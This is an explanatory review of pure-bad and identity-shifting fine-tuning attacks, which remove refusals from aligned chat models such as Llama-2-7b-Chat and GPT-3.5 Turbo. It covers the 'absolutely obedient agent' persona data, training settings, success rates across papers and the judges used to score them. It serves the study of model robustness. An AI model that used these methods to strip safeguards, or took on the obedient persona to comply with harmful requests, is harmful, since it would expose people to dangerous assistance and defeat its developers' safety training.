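# Identity-shifting and pure-bad fine-tuning attacks on aligned chat models

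## What the two attacks are and the terms needed to follow them

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Meta's Llama-2-Chat decline many requests for dangerous or illegal help. Their developers train them to do this, and more training can undo it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and most of it has no malicious purpose. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines a fine-tuning attack roughly as one in which someone manipulates the data, the weights or the training interface so that the updated model strays outside its intended safety limits. This definition excludes cleverly worded prompts, because they leave the model unchanged.

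The pure-bad and identity-shifting fine-tuning attacks have become standard tests of how robust a model's refusals are. Both come from experiments on one open and one closed model in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The pure-bad attack trains a model only on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The identity-shifting attack uses examples with no harmful content that teach the model to present itself as an agent that always obeys. Either attack can make a model answer most harmful requests, including ones that don't appear in the training data.

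### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its developers first train it on very large amounts of text to make those probabilities accurate. This training does not favour refusing or even answering, so the model may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort.

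Two further rounds of training usually turn the predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers show the model requests paired with the answers they want, which for some harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers adjust the chat model so that its answers score well with the second model. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) also describes direct preference optimization, a shortcut that trains the chat model directly on the human comparisons, without the second model. Llama-2-7b-Chat, the open model that recurs throughout this literature, went through instruction tuning and then repeated rounds of human feedback on safety data. A model with this kind of training is called an aligned chat model. "Aligned" here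 means that the model follows instructions and refuses harmful ones, and implies nothing deeper about its goals.

Alignment training makes a model more likely to open its answer to a harmful request with a token like "sorry" or "unfortunately" and continue with a refusal. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and Llama-2-7b-Chat has about seven billion of them. Alignment training does not remove the knowledge a compliant answer would use. Some companies put separate filters around their models, but the refusal itself is learned behaviour, which fine-tuning can change.

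### What fine-tuning changes

Companies fine-tune chat models to get a house style, a fixed output format or better performance on a narrow task. Google Cloud's documentation describes this as adjusting the weights to shrink the gap between the model's predictions and the answers in a labelled dataset. The ordinary uses it lists include teaching a chat model to follow a persona, role or character, and an identity-shifting dataset looks, on its surface, like an exercise of this kind.

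Each training example that Qi and colleagues used has a system prompt, a request and an answer. The system prompt is an instruction that comes before the conversation and sets the model's role, for example by telling it to act as a patient maths tutor. A chat template joins the parts into one string, with fixed tokens marking whose turn it is. The user never sees these tokens, but the model processes them like any others, and the ones that close the user's turn are among the last before the model's answer begins.

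Training looks for a change to the weights that makes the listed answers as probable as possible. With *s* for the system prompt, *u* for the user's request, *a* for the target answer, θ for the original weights and Δθ for the change, Qi and colleagues write the objective in this form:

minimise over Δθ:  Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

The sum runs over all the examples. Each term measures how improbable the target answer is under the model, given the system prompt and the request. A model builds its answer token by token, so the term for a whole answer is the sum of the terms for its tokens. If the model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the term is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.0001, it is about 9.2. Training therefore most strongly raises the probability of answers that the model would not have given by itself, such as an aligned model's compliant answers to harmful requests.

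Two features of the formula explain why an attack is possible. First, it rewards the target answer regardless of its content. A recipe, a refusal and instructions for fraud all enter the sum in the same way, so any judgement about content has to come from whoever picks the data. Second, the sum covers only the examples in the dataset. It has no term that preserves the model's other behaviour, so the weight changes can also alter its refusals of requests outside the dataset. Experiments found that these refusals collapse after ten or a hundred examples, which the formula does not predict and which was surprising when the first results appeared.

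The optimiser makes these changes in small steps, each based on a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Papers on the two attacks differ in batch size, number of epochs and learning rate.

They also differ in which weights they train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. Hsu and colleagues write the change to one weight matrix as ΔW = ABᵀ, where A and B are long and thin. A square attention matrix in Llama-2-7b-Chat is 4,096 by 4,096, so it has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, which Hsu and colleagues used, A and B have 65,536 entries between them. They applied LoRA to two matrices in each layer, which for this model comes to about 4.2 million trained numbers, or 0.06 per cent of the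 total. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* tells customers that LoRA costs less and needs less data, while full fine-tuning can reach higher quality. Researchers have weakened models' refusals with both methods, even though LoRA trains so few numbers.

### Who is in a position to attack

In the simplest case, the attacker has the model's weights. Meta and other developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and an attacker can then choose the training data, the objective and every setting without anyone else's involvement. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) reports removing the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B for under $200 while preserving the model's general capabilities.

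Other developers keep the weights and sell a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains the model on it, and the customer can use the tuned model but cannot download it. Qi and colleagues designed their threat model to cover this narrower case, in which the attacker designs the training data and the provider trains the model with its default algorithm. When they attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service in 2023, the number of epochs was the only setting they could change.

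A provider that offers fine-tuning as a service can inspect the data before training and test the model afterwards, which it cannot do when users fine-tune open weights themselves. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes checking each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocking deployment if too many answers fail in any one of them. The guide also sets a minimum of ten examples for a training file, which is also the size of the original identity-shifting dataset.

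According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations new to it on May 7, 2026, and will accept no new jobs from existing customers from January 6, 2027. The same page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions, so outsiders can no longer rerun the half of the original experiments that used this closed model. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's own Nova models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama 3 models.

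Some newer services fit neither description well. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a product in which the customer supplies the data and writes the training loop and objective, while the company runs the hardware. This gives the customer nearly as much freedom as having the weights. But most of the models offered are open-weight, so an attacker would mainly gain the computing power to fine-tune models of up to a trillion parameters.

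Li and colleagues list four kinds of access: direct access to the weights, use of a service, inserting bad samples into a dataset, and publishing a tampered-with LoRA adapter (a small add-on to a model) for others to download. The last two can cause harm through a victim who doesn't intend any. In the pure-bad and identity-shifting experiments, the person who chooses the data is also the person who wants to remove the refusals.

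### The two attacks and their names

A pure-bad dataset consists entirely of harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Qi and colleagues took 10, 50 or 100 such pairs from a public Anthropic collection of conversations in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a model. They checked by hand that every pair was harmful. They tested on separate requests because the attack is meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests in general, not just to make it repeat its training answers. Hsu and colleagues use the same setting and call their 100 harmful examples "PureBad".

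The identity-shifting dataset contains no harmful requests. Qi and colleagues wrote ten short conversations under a system prompt that gives the model a new name and instructs it to obey. In some, the model restates its new identity, and in the others it gives a fixed, agreeable opening and then carries out a harmless request. They called the persona an "absolutely obedient agent", which later work abbreviates to AOA. They designed the attack for the fine-tuning service, where a provider with a good filter might catch the harmful pairs used in the pure-bad attack.

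This makes the identity-shifting attack hard to classify. Qi and colleagues call its data "implicitly harmful" and place it between openly harmful data and benign fine-tuning, which is fine-tuning on ordinary data by someone who doesn't intend to weaken refusals. Benign fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, though less. The attack differs from benign fine-tuning in the purpose and design of its examples, both of which are hard to infer from any single example.

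Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors, where bad behaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger, from a general drift in safety that needs no trigger. The pure-bad attack clearly causes drift. The identity-shifting attack is less clear, because Qi and colleagues tested their model with the same system prompt and form of request used in training, and either could be acting as a trigger. *No Two Devils Alike* (Leong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence against this, since removing the system prompts did not notably change the harmfulness of the attacked models. Drift therefore seems the better label for both attacks, at least on the one model that paper studied.

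The attacks' names vary from paper to paper. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) uses terms close to the originals, *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) uses the abbreviation, and *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses its own variant.

| Work | Name for the pure-bad attack | Name for the identity-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Harmful examples demonstration attack (10, 50 or 100 examples) | Identity shifting attack (10 examples) |
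| Leong and colleagues | Explicit Harmful Attack, EHA (10) | Identity-Shifting Attack, ISA (10) |
| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* | Harmful Examples (100) | Identity Shifting (100) |
| Hsu and colleagues | PureBad, as the name of the dataset (100) | – |
| *Attack via Overfitting* | – | AOA attack |
| *Safety at One Shot* | Harmful fine-tuning attack | Identity Role Shift Attack (100) |

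Papers can report different results for the same named attack because they use different data or training settings. Leong and colleagues reused the original ten identity-shifting examples but assembled their own ten harmful pairs, with requests from a public test set called AdvBench and answers from a model that had no safety training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* reused the original 100 harmful pairs but enlarged the identity-shifting set from 10 examples to 100, because ten could not fill a training batch of 64. Its experiments also ran for 25 epochs, whereas Qi and colleagues had mostly used between three and ten.

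### How papers score the result

Researchers measure an attack by sending the fine-tuned model a list of harmful requests and grading its responses. Qi and colleagues gathered 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and used GPT-4 to grade the responses. Most later work on the two attacks reports at least one of three numbers.

- The harmfulness score is the judge's rating of an answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), averaged over all the test requests.
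- The harmfulness rate is the share of test requests whose answer gets a 5.
- The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that count as answered, under a rule that each paper sets for itself.

The score and the rate can rank two models differently. A model that gets a 5 on four requests out of ten and a 1 on the other six has a score of 2.6 and a rate of 40 per cent. A model that gets a 3 on all ten has a higher score, 3.0, but a rate of zero. The attack success rate depends even more on how it is defined. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the answer contains no keywords from a list of refusal terms, so an evasive or nonsensical reply can count as a success even though a judge model might grade it as harmless.

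## The 2023 experiments that introduced both attacks

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in August 2023, and Meta's guide for Llama-2 recommended fine-tuning at about the same time. In October, Qi and six colleagues at Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford posted a paper on how fine-tuning could affect a model's refusals. They argued that the companies' safety work mostly governed how a finished model responds to prompts and didn't cover customers who could continue training it. They presented the work as a talk at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in May 2024.

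The team attacked two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They did full fine-tuning of the Llama model on their own hardware with Meta's published training code, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo by sending their data to OpenAI's service. In testing, they set both models to always pick the most probable next token, which removes randomness from the answers but not from the training.

### The test requests and the judge

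The 330 test requests cover 11 uses that OpenAI's policy forbids: illegal activity, child abuse content, hate and violence, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, adult content, political campaigning, privacy violations and tailored financial advice. Meta's policy forbids most of them too. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not weight answers by potential harm, so an answer that gives tailored financial advice raises the harmfulness rate as much as one that provides malware.

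Some of the requests came from the Anthropic collection that also supplied the pure-bad training pairs. The team reworded these so that a compliant model would produce something harmful in its first reply. Others came from a public set of harmful prompts, and language models wrote the rest, including a GPT-3.5 Turbo that the team had already put through the pure-bad attack. The team left out legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-stakes government decisions because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 mostly complied with such requests anyway. That is reasonable in a study of lost refusals, but it means the near-zero starting rates were measured on requests the models tend to refuse.

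GPT-4 graded each answer using the model developer's usage policy, the user's request and a scoring guide, and had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. A refusal scores 1, an answer that contains clearly prohibited material but does not directly do what the user wanted scores 4, and only full compliance scores 5. The harmfulness rate counts only 5s, so it leaves out some answers that most people would call harmful. GPT-4 applied OpenAI's policy to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's to Llama-2, so small differences between the two models may not mean much.

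Four of the researchers checked the GPT-4 judge by hand on 400 answers. Their exact scores agreed with GPT-4's only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.539, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they reduced the scale to harmful or not harmful, kappa rose to 0.792. The judge is therefore better at telling whether an answer is harmful than at telling a 4 from a 5, which is the distinction the harmfulness rate depends on. This weakness can't account for jumps from near zero to 80 or 90 per cent, but it could easily account for a gap of a few points. All 400 answers came from versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the check does not directly cover the Llama-2 results.

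### Ten harmful pairs and five updates

For the pure-bad attack, Qi and colleagues trained each model for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful pairs. They added a short system prompt to every pair telling the model to be helpful and follow users' instructions, and used the same prompt when testing the original and fine-tuned models. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of requests out of 330 in brackets, followed by the mean harmfulness score.

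| Model | Before | 10 pairs | 50 pairs | 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate | 1.8% (6) | 88.8% (293) | 87.0% (287) | 91.8% (303) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, score | 1.13 | 4.75 | 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, rate | 0.3% (1) | 50.0% (165) | 80.3% (265) | 80.0% (264) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, score | 1.06 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 4.54 |

The ten-pair attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Its effect on Llama-2 looks weaker, but that model received only five updates, because the batch size was ten and training lasted five epochs. Llama-2 gave answers with the top harmfulness score to 1 of 330 requests before the training and to 165 afterwards.

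The change to each weight was also small. The team used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales its updates so that, early in training, each one moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. The learning rate was 0.00005, so five updates could move a weight by about 0.00025. But full fine-tuning can change all seven billion weights at once, and many small, coordinated changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

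The Llama-2 row can't quite establish that 50 examples work better than ten, because the number of updates rose along with the number of examples. At the same batch size, 50 pairs meant 25 updates and 100 pairs meant 50. Ten pairs with more epochs might have done as well as 50. Varying the number of epochs for the 100-pair attack made little difference, but the shortest of those runs was three epochs, or 30 updates on Llama-2, which is already well past the range where the extra training might matter. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the number of updates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since the company set the batch size.

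If half of Llama-2's answers scored a 5 after the five updates and the overall mean was 3.58, the other half must have averaged about 2.2. That suggests a mixture of refusals and guarded or partial answers, and that the model had lost much of its safety behavior but not all of it. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost much more of it after fine-tuning on the same ten pairs.

None of the test requests appeared in the attack data, but those from the Anthropic collection may resemble the training pairs in style. The team also ran the attacked models on the 520 requests of AdvBench, counting any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. After the 100-pair attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 85.0 per cent of the requests and Llama-2 answered 95.6 per cent, up from 0.4 and 0 per cent before the attack. These results show that the attack changed how the models treat harmful requests in general.

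Ten question-and-answer pairs hold too little information to teach a model malware, fraud and the other nine subjects. The original models must already have been able to produce most of these answers, and the training made them stop refusing. Qi and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". That is a natural guess, and the five updates show that a very small change can turn a refusing model into a complying one. They don't show which part of the model's processing changed, or whether some of the original safety training remains. Answering those questions requires measurements inside the model, which the 2023 paper doesn't include.

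### Ten harmless examples

Five of the ten identity-shifting examples restate the obedient persona, and the other five carry out everyday requests after the fixed opening. Qi and colleagues borrowed the persona and the opening from two tricks that people already used in prompts, asking a model to play a character without rules and getting it to begin its answer with words of agreement.

| Model | Before | 3 epochs | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
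|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rate | 0% (0) | 7.3% (24) | 49.1% (162) | 87.3% (288) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, score | 1.00 | 1.32 | 3.08 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, rate | 0% (0) | 54.2% (179) | 72.1% (238) | 68.2% (225) |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, score | 1.02 | 3.84 | 4.27 | 4.15 |

The batch size for Llama-2 was again ten, so each epoch was one update. After three updates on data with no harmful examples, the model fully complied with more than half of the test requests. After five, it complied with 238. The pure-bad attack had led it to comply with 165, using the same learning rate and the same number of examples and updates.

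Ten harmless examples did more damage than ten harmful ones on Llama-2, but less on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the harmfulness rate after five epochs was 49.1 per cent with the harmless examples and 88.8 per cent with the harmful ones. These results don't establish a general ranking of the two attacks, especially as the team tested them under different system prompts and with differently worded requests. But the Llama-2 result does show that an attack on refusals need not contain the behaviour it is meant to elicit.

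GPT-3.5 Turbo also changed in a different way from Llama-2. At five epochs, halfway through the attack, 49.1 per cent of its answers scored 5 and the mean score was 3.08, so the other answers averaged about 1.2. Nearly all of those must have been plain refusals, which means the model refused about half the requests outright and fully complied with the rest. For Llama-2 at five epochs, the same calculation gives about 2.4, so many more of its answers could have fallen between refusal and full compliance. Qi and colleagues do not discuss this difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo's first few words may determine whether it complies, but the averages alone can't confirm this.

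It is unclear from the results why GPT-3.5 Turbo needed ten epochs to reach roughly the same point as Llama-2 did after five. Its alignment training may have made it more resistant to this kind of data, or OpenAI's service may have used a lower learning rate or a different batch size. We can't tell which explanation is right because the number of epochs was the only visible setting.

### Testing the persona prompt by itself

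Qi and colleagues tested the identity-shifting models with the persona's system prompt still in place, so the prompt might have bypassed refusals even without fine-tuning. Prompts that ask a model to play an obedient character were a well-known way around refusals in 2023.

The persona prompt alone did not cause the harmful answers. The "before" column in the identity-shifting results shows the original models with that prompt, and neither gave an answer that received the top harmfulness score of 5. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 1.00 after rounding, so GPT-4 rated all or nearly all of its 330 answers harmless. Under the milder prompt in the pure-bad experiments, six of its answers had received a 5. The persona prompt seems, if anything, to have made the model more cautious. Qi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have deliberately trained it to resist role-playing tricks of this kind.

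This is the most important control in the paper. The prompt was the same before and after fine-tuning, so the increase from 0 to 87.3 per cent must come from the change in the weights. It also shows that a model can resist a trick in a prompt without resisting training on the same trick.

The control leaves the fine-tuned model untested without the persona prompt, so the prompt could still be acting as a trigger. This matters a great deal for explaining the attack but hardly changes the practical threat, because the attacker writes the system prompt and can leave it in.

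Later work gives some reason to take the gap seriously. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) argue that prompt templates are crucial to whether a model stays safe after fine-tuning on ordinary data. However, the test without system prompts by Leong and colleagues suggests a general weakening of safety.

### What the attacked models could still do

A model that answers every request with confident nonsense would be no use to an attacker. The scoring guide partly guards against counting such answers, since an answer must fulfil the request to score a 5. Human raters also found some of the harmful answers realistic and practical. Qi and colleagues also tested three fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on MT-Bench, a test of general ability in which a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10.

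The original model scored 8.00. After the 100-pair pure-bad attack it scored 7.46, and after ten epochs of identity-shifting it scored 6.62. For comparison, Llama-2-70b-Chat, the largest of Meta's Llama-2 chat models, scored 6.86 on the benchmark's leaderboard. The identity-shifting attack reduced the model's general ability considerably more than the pure-bad attack did, perhaps because ten epochs of training on the same ten short, repetitive answers narrowed its style. The team did not measure this effect for Llama-2.

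On a few legal tasks, the pure-bad version of GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than the original when it had to write an answer and worse when it had to choose one. For example, its accuracy at supplying a missing legal citation rose from 3.8 to 7.5 per cent, while its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about causation fell from 70.9 to 59.8 per cent. The researchers present this as a curiosity, not a full survey of what changed, which seems right for a few tasks and one model. The gains do rule out the idea that the attack only damaged the model's abilities.

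### Training fewer numbers

All the Llama-2 results so far come from full fine-tuning. In an appendix, Qi and colleagues repeated both attacks with LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter, and prefix tuning, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small number of added ones. In prefix tuning, the added weights are a set of vectors that the model processes before the text. They searched for the settings that worked best in each case, as an attacker would.

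| Method (Llama-2-7b-Chat) | Pure-bad, 100 pairs | Identity-shifting, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 80.0% | 72.1% |
| LoRA | 80.6% | 67.3% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 67.6% | 13.9% |
| Prefix tuning | 42.4% | 0% |

LoRA did practically as well as full fine-tuning in both attacks. This result had the widest consequences, because LoRA takes little compute and many people who fine-tune open models use it. Qi and colleagues say that LoRA, LLaMA-Adapter and prefix tuning all suffer from similar safety problems. That is fair for the pure-bad attack but overstates their findings for the identity-shifting attack, which mostly failed with LLaMA-Adapter and produced no top-scored answers with prefix tuning.

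The paper doesn't explain this. The identity-shifting attack trains on harmless examples, so it produces harmful answers only if the change carries over to requests unlike those in the data. Prefix tuning may let the model learn the persona's phrases without that carryover. Ten examples may also be too few for prefix tuning, since the pure-bad runs in the comparison had 100. A ten-pair pure-bad attack with prefix tuning would have helped separate the two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

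### How firm the numbers are

The main results give one figure for each setting, from a single run. Even if training were perfectly repeatable, a rate of about 70 per cent measured on 330 requests would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Training also varies between runs, and the results of the identity-shifting attack appear to vary particularly widely. *LoX* (2025), a paper about a defence against fine-tuning attacks, reports success rates of 85, 78 and 90 per cent for three runs of the attack on an undefended Llama-2-7B model. For three runs on an undefended version of Mistral-7B, another open model, the rates were 68, 0 and 42 per cent.

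With that much variation, several patterns in the 2023 results may be due to chance. Llama-2's decline from 72.1 to 68.2 per cent between five and ten epochs of identity-shifting amounts to 13 requests and probably means nothing, and neither does the small dip in GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate between 10 and 50 harmful pairs. Identity-shifting beat the ten-pair pure-bad attack on Llama-2 by a larger margin, 22 points, but that comparison also rests on one run of each attack. The central finding is not due to chance, because rates this far above zero appeared in two models, under two attacks and on two sets of test requests.

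Outsiders could directly check only part of this work. Qi and colleagues released their training code but restricted access to the test requests, and published the AdvBench figures so that others could compare results. They told OpenAI about their findings before publication because, to their knowledge, neither dataset had triggered the service's safety checks. They accepted that OpenAI might change the service in response, making the GPT-3.5 Turbo results impossible to reproduce.

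### Which part of the identity data does the work

The identity-shifting experiment doesn't test whether the attack works by giving the model a new, obedient identity, as its name implies. The ten training examples combine statements of identity, a fixed agreeable opening and a system prompt that demands obedience, and Qi and colleagues never trained a model on one of these without the others. The model might have learned to be a different character, or it might equally have learned to start every answer in the same agreeable way and then comply with harmful requests because a refusal would no longer fit the beginning of the sentence.

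A useful comparison would have been to fine-tune the model for the same number of updates on ten harmless examples with ordinary answers, no persona and no fixed opening. If that had also broken the model's refusals, neither the persona nor the opening would have been necessary. The paper's closest runs used benign instruction data and raised harmfulness much less. But they used thousands of examples, a larger batch size and, for the main results, a lower learning rate, so they differ from the attack in too many ways to serve as its control.

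The attack's success may depend on more than the content of the ten examples. *Attack via Overfitting* retested them on Llama-2-7b in 2025 and found that shuffling their order cut the success rate from 78 per cent to as little as 8 per cent. In the original set-up, all ten examples went into one batch, so their order should have made almost no difference. The retest probably used smaller batches, although the paper describes its settings as the same.

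## Success rates on other models, and how success is scored

Since 2023, researchers have run the two attacks on newer Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT models. Most of these runs are undefended baselines in papers that test a defence or propose a different attack. Training data, settings and scoring rules therefore vary between papers, and few teams repeat a run.

Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) used identity-shifting as a baseline attack in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*. On Llama-3.1-8B, its success rate was 23.67 per cent with full fine-tuning and 64.00 per cent with LoRA. Its success rates were less than 59.13 per cent on GPT-4o and 70.20 per cent on GPT-4.1.

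All the rates in the table come from undefended models. A dash means the paper's main text does not specify the training method, and "service" means OpenAI did the training.

| Attack and data | Model | Method | What counts as a success | Success rate | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure-bad, 100 pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | LoRA | No refusal phrase | 95.76% | Hsu and colleagues |
| Pure-bad, 100 pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Full | No refusal phrase | 95.45% | Hsu and colleagues |
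| Pure-bad, 100 pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LoRA | No refusal phrase | 94.85% | Hsu and colleagues |
| Pure-bad, 100 pairs | Llama-3.1-8B / Mistral-7B / Qwen2.5-7B | – | "Harmful" from a trained classifier | 95.5 / 98.5 / 98.8% | *Safety at One Shot* |
| Pure-bad, 100 pairs | The team's own aligned Llama-2-7B | – | Score of 5 from GPT-4o mini | 63% | *LoX* |
| Pure-bad, pairs from a public contest | Llama-3-8B / Qwen3-8B | Full | Score above 3 from GPT-4.1-mini | 95.00 / 95.77% | *Attack via Overfitting* |
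| Pure-bad, pairs from a public contest | GPT-4o / GPT-4.1 | Service | Score above 3 from GPT-4.1-mini | 98.85 / 98.46% | *Attack via Overfitting* |
| Identity-shifting, 100 rewritten examples | Llama-3.1-8B / Mistral-7B / Qwen2.5-7B | – | "Harmful" from a trained classifier | 84.5 / 81.8 / 90.3% | *Safety at One Shot* |
| Identity-shifting, original 10 | The team's own aligned Llama-2-7B | – | Score of 5 from GPT-4o mini | 84.3% (mean of three runs) | *LoX* |
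| Identity-shifting, original 10 | The team's own aligned Mistral-7B | – | Score of 5 from GPT-4o mini | 68, 0 and 42% (three runs) | *LoX* |
| Identity-shifting, original 10 in shuffled order | Llama-3-8B / Qwen3-8B | Full | Score above 3 from GPT-4.1-mini | 40.75 / 48.08% | *Attack via Overfitting* |
| Identity-shifting, original 10 in shuffled order | GPT-4o / GPT-4.1 | Service | Score above 3 from GPT-4.1-mini | 11.15 / 16.15% | *Attack via Overfitting* |
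| Identity-shifting, 10 rewritten examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Full / LoRA | "Yes" from GPT-5-mini | 23.67 / 64.00% | Yoon and colleagues |

### Pure-bad training gives similar results almost everywhere

Three teams measured pure-bad success rates of 94.85, 95.00 and 95.5 per cent on Llama-3 models with eight billion parameters. They did not all use the same harmful pairs, and each counted success by a different rule. *Attack via Overfitting* covers ten models, and its lowest pure-bad success rate is 95.00 per cent. The newest open model in the table is Qwen3-8B, from 2025, so these results don't cover the far larger open models released since.

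Models with similar final rates can differ in how hard they were to attack. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2 with a learning rate of 0.00005 but needed 0.001, twenty times as high, to remove Llama-3's refusals. A team that reused the Llama-2 settings might have concluded that Llama-3 resists the attack. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 refused slightly less often than Llama-2, so a model's refusal rate is a poor guide to how well its refusals survive training.

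One remedy is to search over settings for each model, as an attacker with the weights would. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for attacks that modify a model, does this for both LoRA and full fine-tuning on purely harmful data. It repeats the search with 1,350 passages of harmless book text as a control, to separate damage done by harmful content from damage done by aggressive training. Most of the baselines in the table cannot separate the two.

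Differences between models are easier to see when only some of the training data is harmful, because most models give harmful answers close to 100 per cent of the time when all of it is. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mixed harmful pairs into a dataset of 1,000 examples for classifying film reviews. On an undefended Llama-2-7B, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.3 per cent with no harmful pairs to 33.7 per cent with 100 and 61.7 per cent with 200. With 100 harmful pairs, Gemma2-9B reached 64.3 per cent and Qwen2-7B reached 25.5 per cent.

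Training settings also matter more than the scoring rule when the harmful data is diluted. Hsu and colleagues mixed 100 harmful pairs with 1,000 dialogue summaries and got an attack success rate of 20.61 per cent on Llama-3-8B. *Safety at One Shot* reports 99.1 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B after mixing 100 harmful pairs with examples from the same summarisation dataset. The scoring rule probably doesn't explain the gap, because Hsu and colleagues used the looser rule, which counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success.

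The 63 per cent in *LoX* is the one low pure-bad result. *LoX* attacked its own aligned version of the plain Llama-2-7B text predictor rather than Meta's chat model. The alignment used direct preference optimization on 65,600 examples from a public preference dataset. The resulting assistant was weak even before any attack, averaging 2.08 for helpfulness on ordinary requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Such a model may stop refusing and still answer too poorly to earn the top harmfulness score, which is the only score that counts as a success in *LoX*.

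### Several recipes share the name "identity-shifting"

Identity-shifting results vary much more widely, from 23.67 to 84.5 per cent on Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 models of the same size. This is partly because the name "identity-shifting" covers different datasets.

*LoX* trains on the ten handwritten examples from 2023 for ten epochs with five examples per batch, for 20 updates in total. *Attack via Overfitting* uses the same ten examples in shuffled order to compare ten models. *Attack via Overfitting* had already found that shuffling could nearly disable the attack on Llama-2-7b, so the identity-shifting rates in this comparison are for a deliberately weakened version. On the full AdvBench set, the shuffled data still gave a rate of 50.00 per cent on that model, far above the worst shuffled result of 8 per cent on a subset.

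*Safety at One Shot* uses 100 examples, ten times as many as the original 2023 set, and covers a much wider range of tasks. Its examples are ordinary instruction data, rewritten so that the model calls itself an absolutely obedient agent and opens every answer with agreement. Yoon and colleagues took ten everyday requests from an earlier dataset, put the persona instruction before each, and added a fixed opening to each answer. In the 2023 set, by contrast, half the examples only restate the identity.

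Hu and colleagues also tested a defence against identity-shifting attacks, under a threat model where the attacker mixes harmful pairs into ordinary data. The original identity-shifting experiment was meant to show that harmless examples can remove refusals. A high success rate no longer shows this if harmful pairs remain in the dataset.

The success rate of the same attack also depends on the length of training and the learning rate. Yoon and colleagues trained their open models for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001, a fifth of the rate Qi and colleagues had used on Llama-2. With ten examples and a batch size of one, each model received ten small updates. Their 23.67 per cent for full fine-tuning could therefore reflect light training more than any resistance in Llama-3.1. LoRA reached 64.00 per cent in the same study, which is odd because Qi and colleagues had found it slightly weaker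 than full fine-tuning for this attack.

On the closed models, *Attack via Overfitting* reports identity-shifting rates of 48.85 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.15 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 11.15 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper suggests that more capable models are harder to make obedient. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. The experiment used only the shuffled data, and its rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo is little more than half the 87.3 per cent that Qi and colleagues reached with the original order and a different judge, which makes it a shaky basis for ranking the newer models.

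The highest identity-shifting rates come from papers about defences, where a strong undefended attack makes the defence look useful, and the lowest come from papers that propose a rival attack, which looks better against a weak baseline. Differences between the recipes could also explain this pattern, and nothing suggests that anyone manipulated a result. But researchers have little reason to tune a baseline they hope to beat, so the low rates are better read as what the attack achieved under those settings than as the most it can do.

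### What each scoring rule counts

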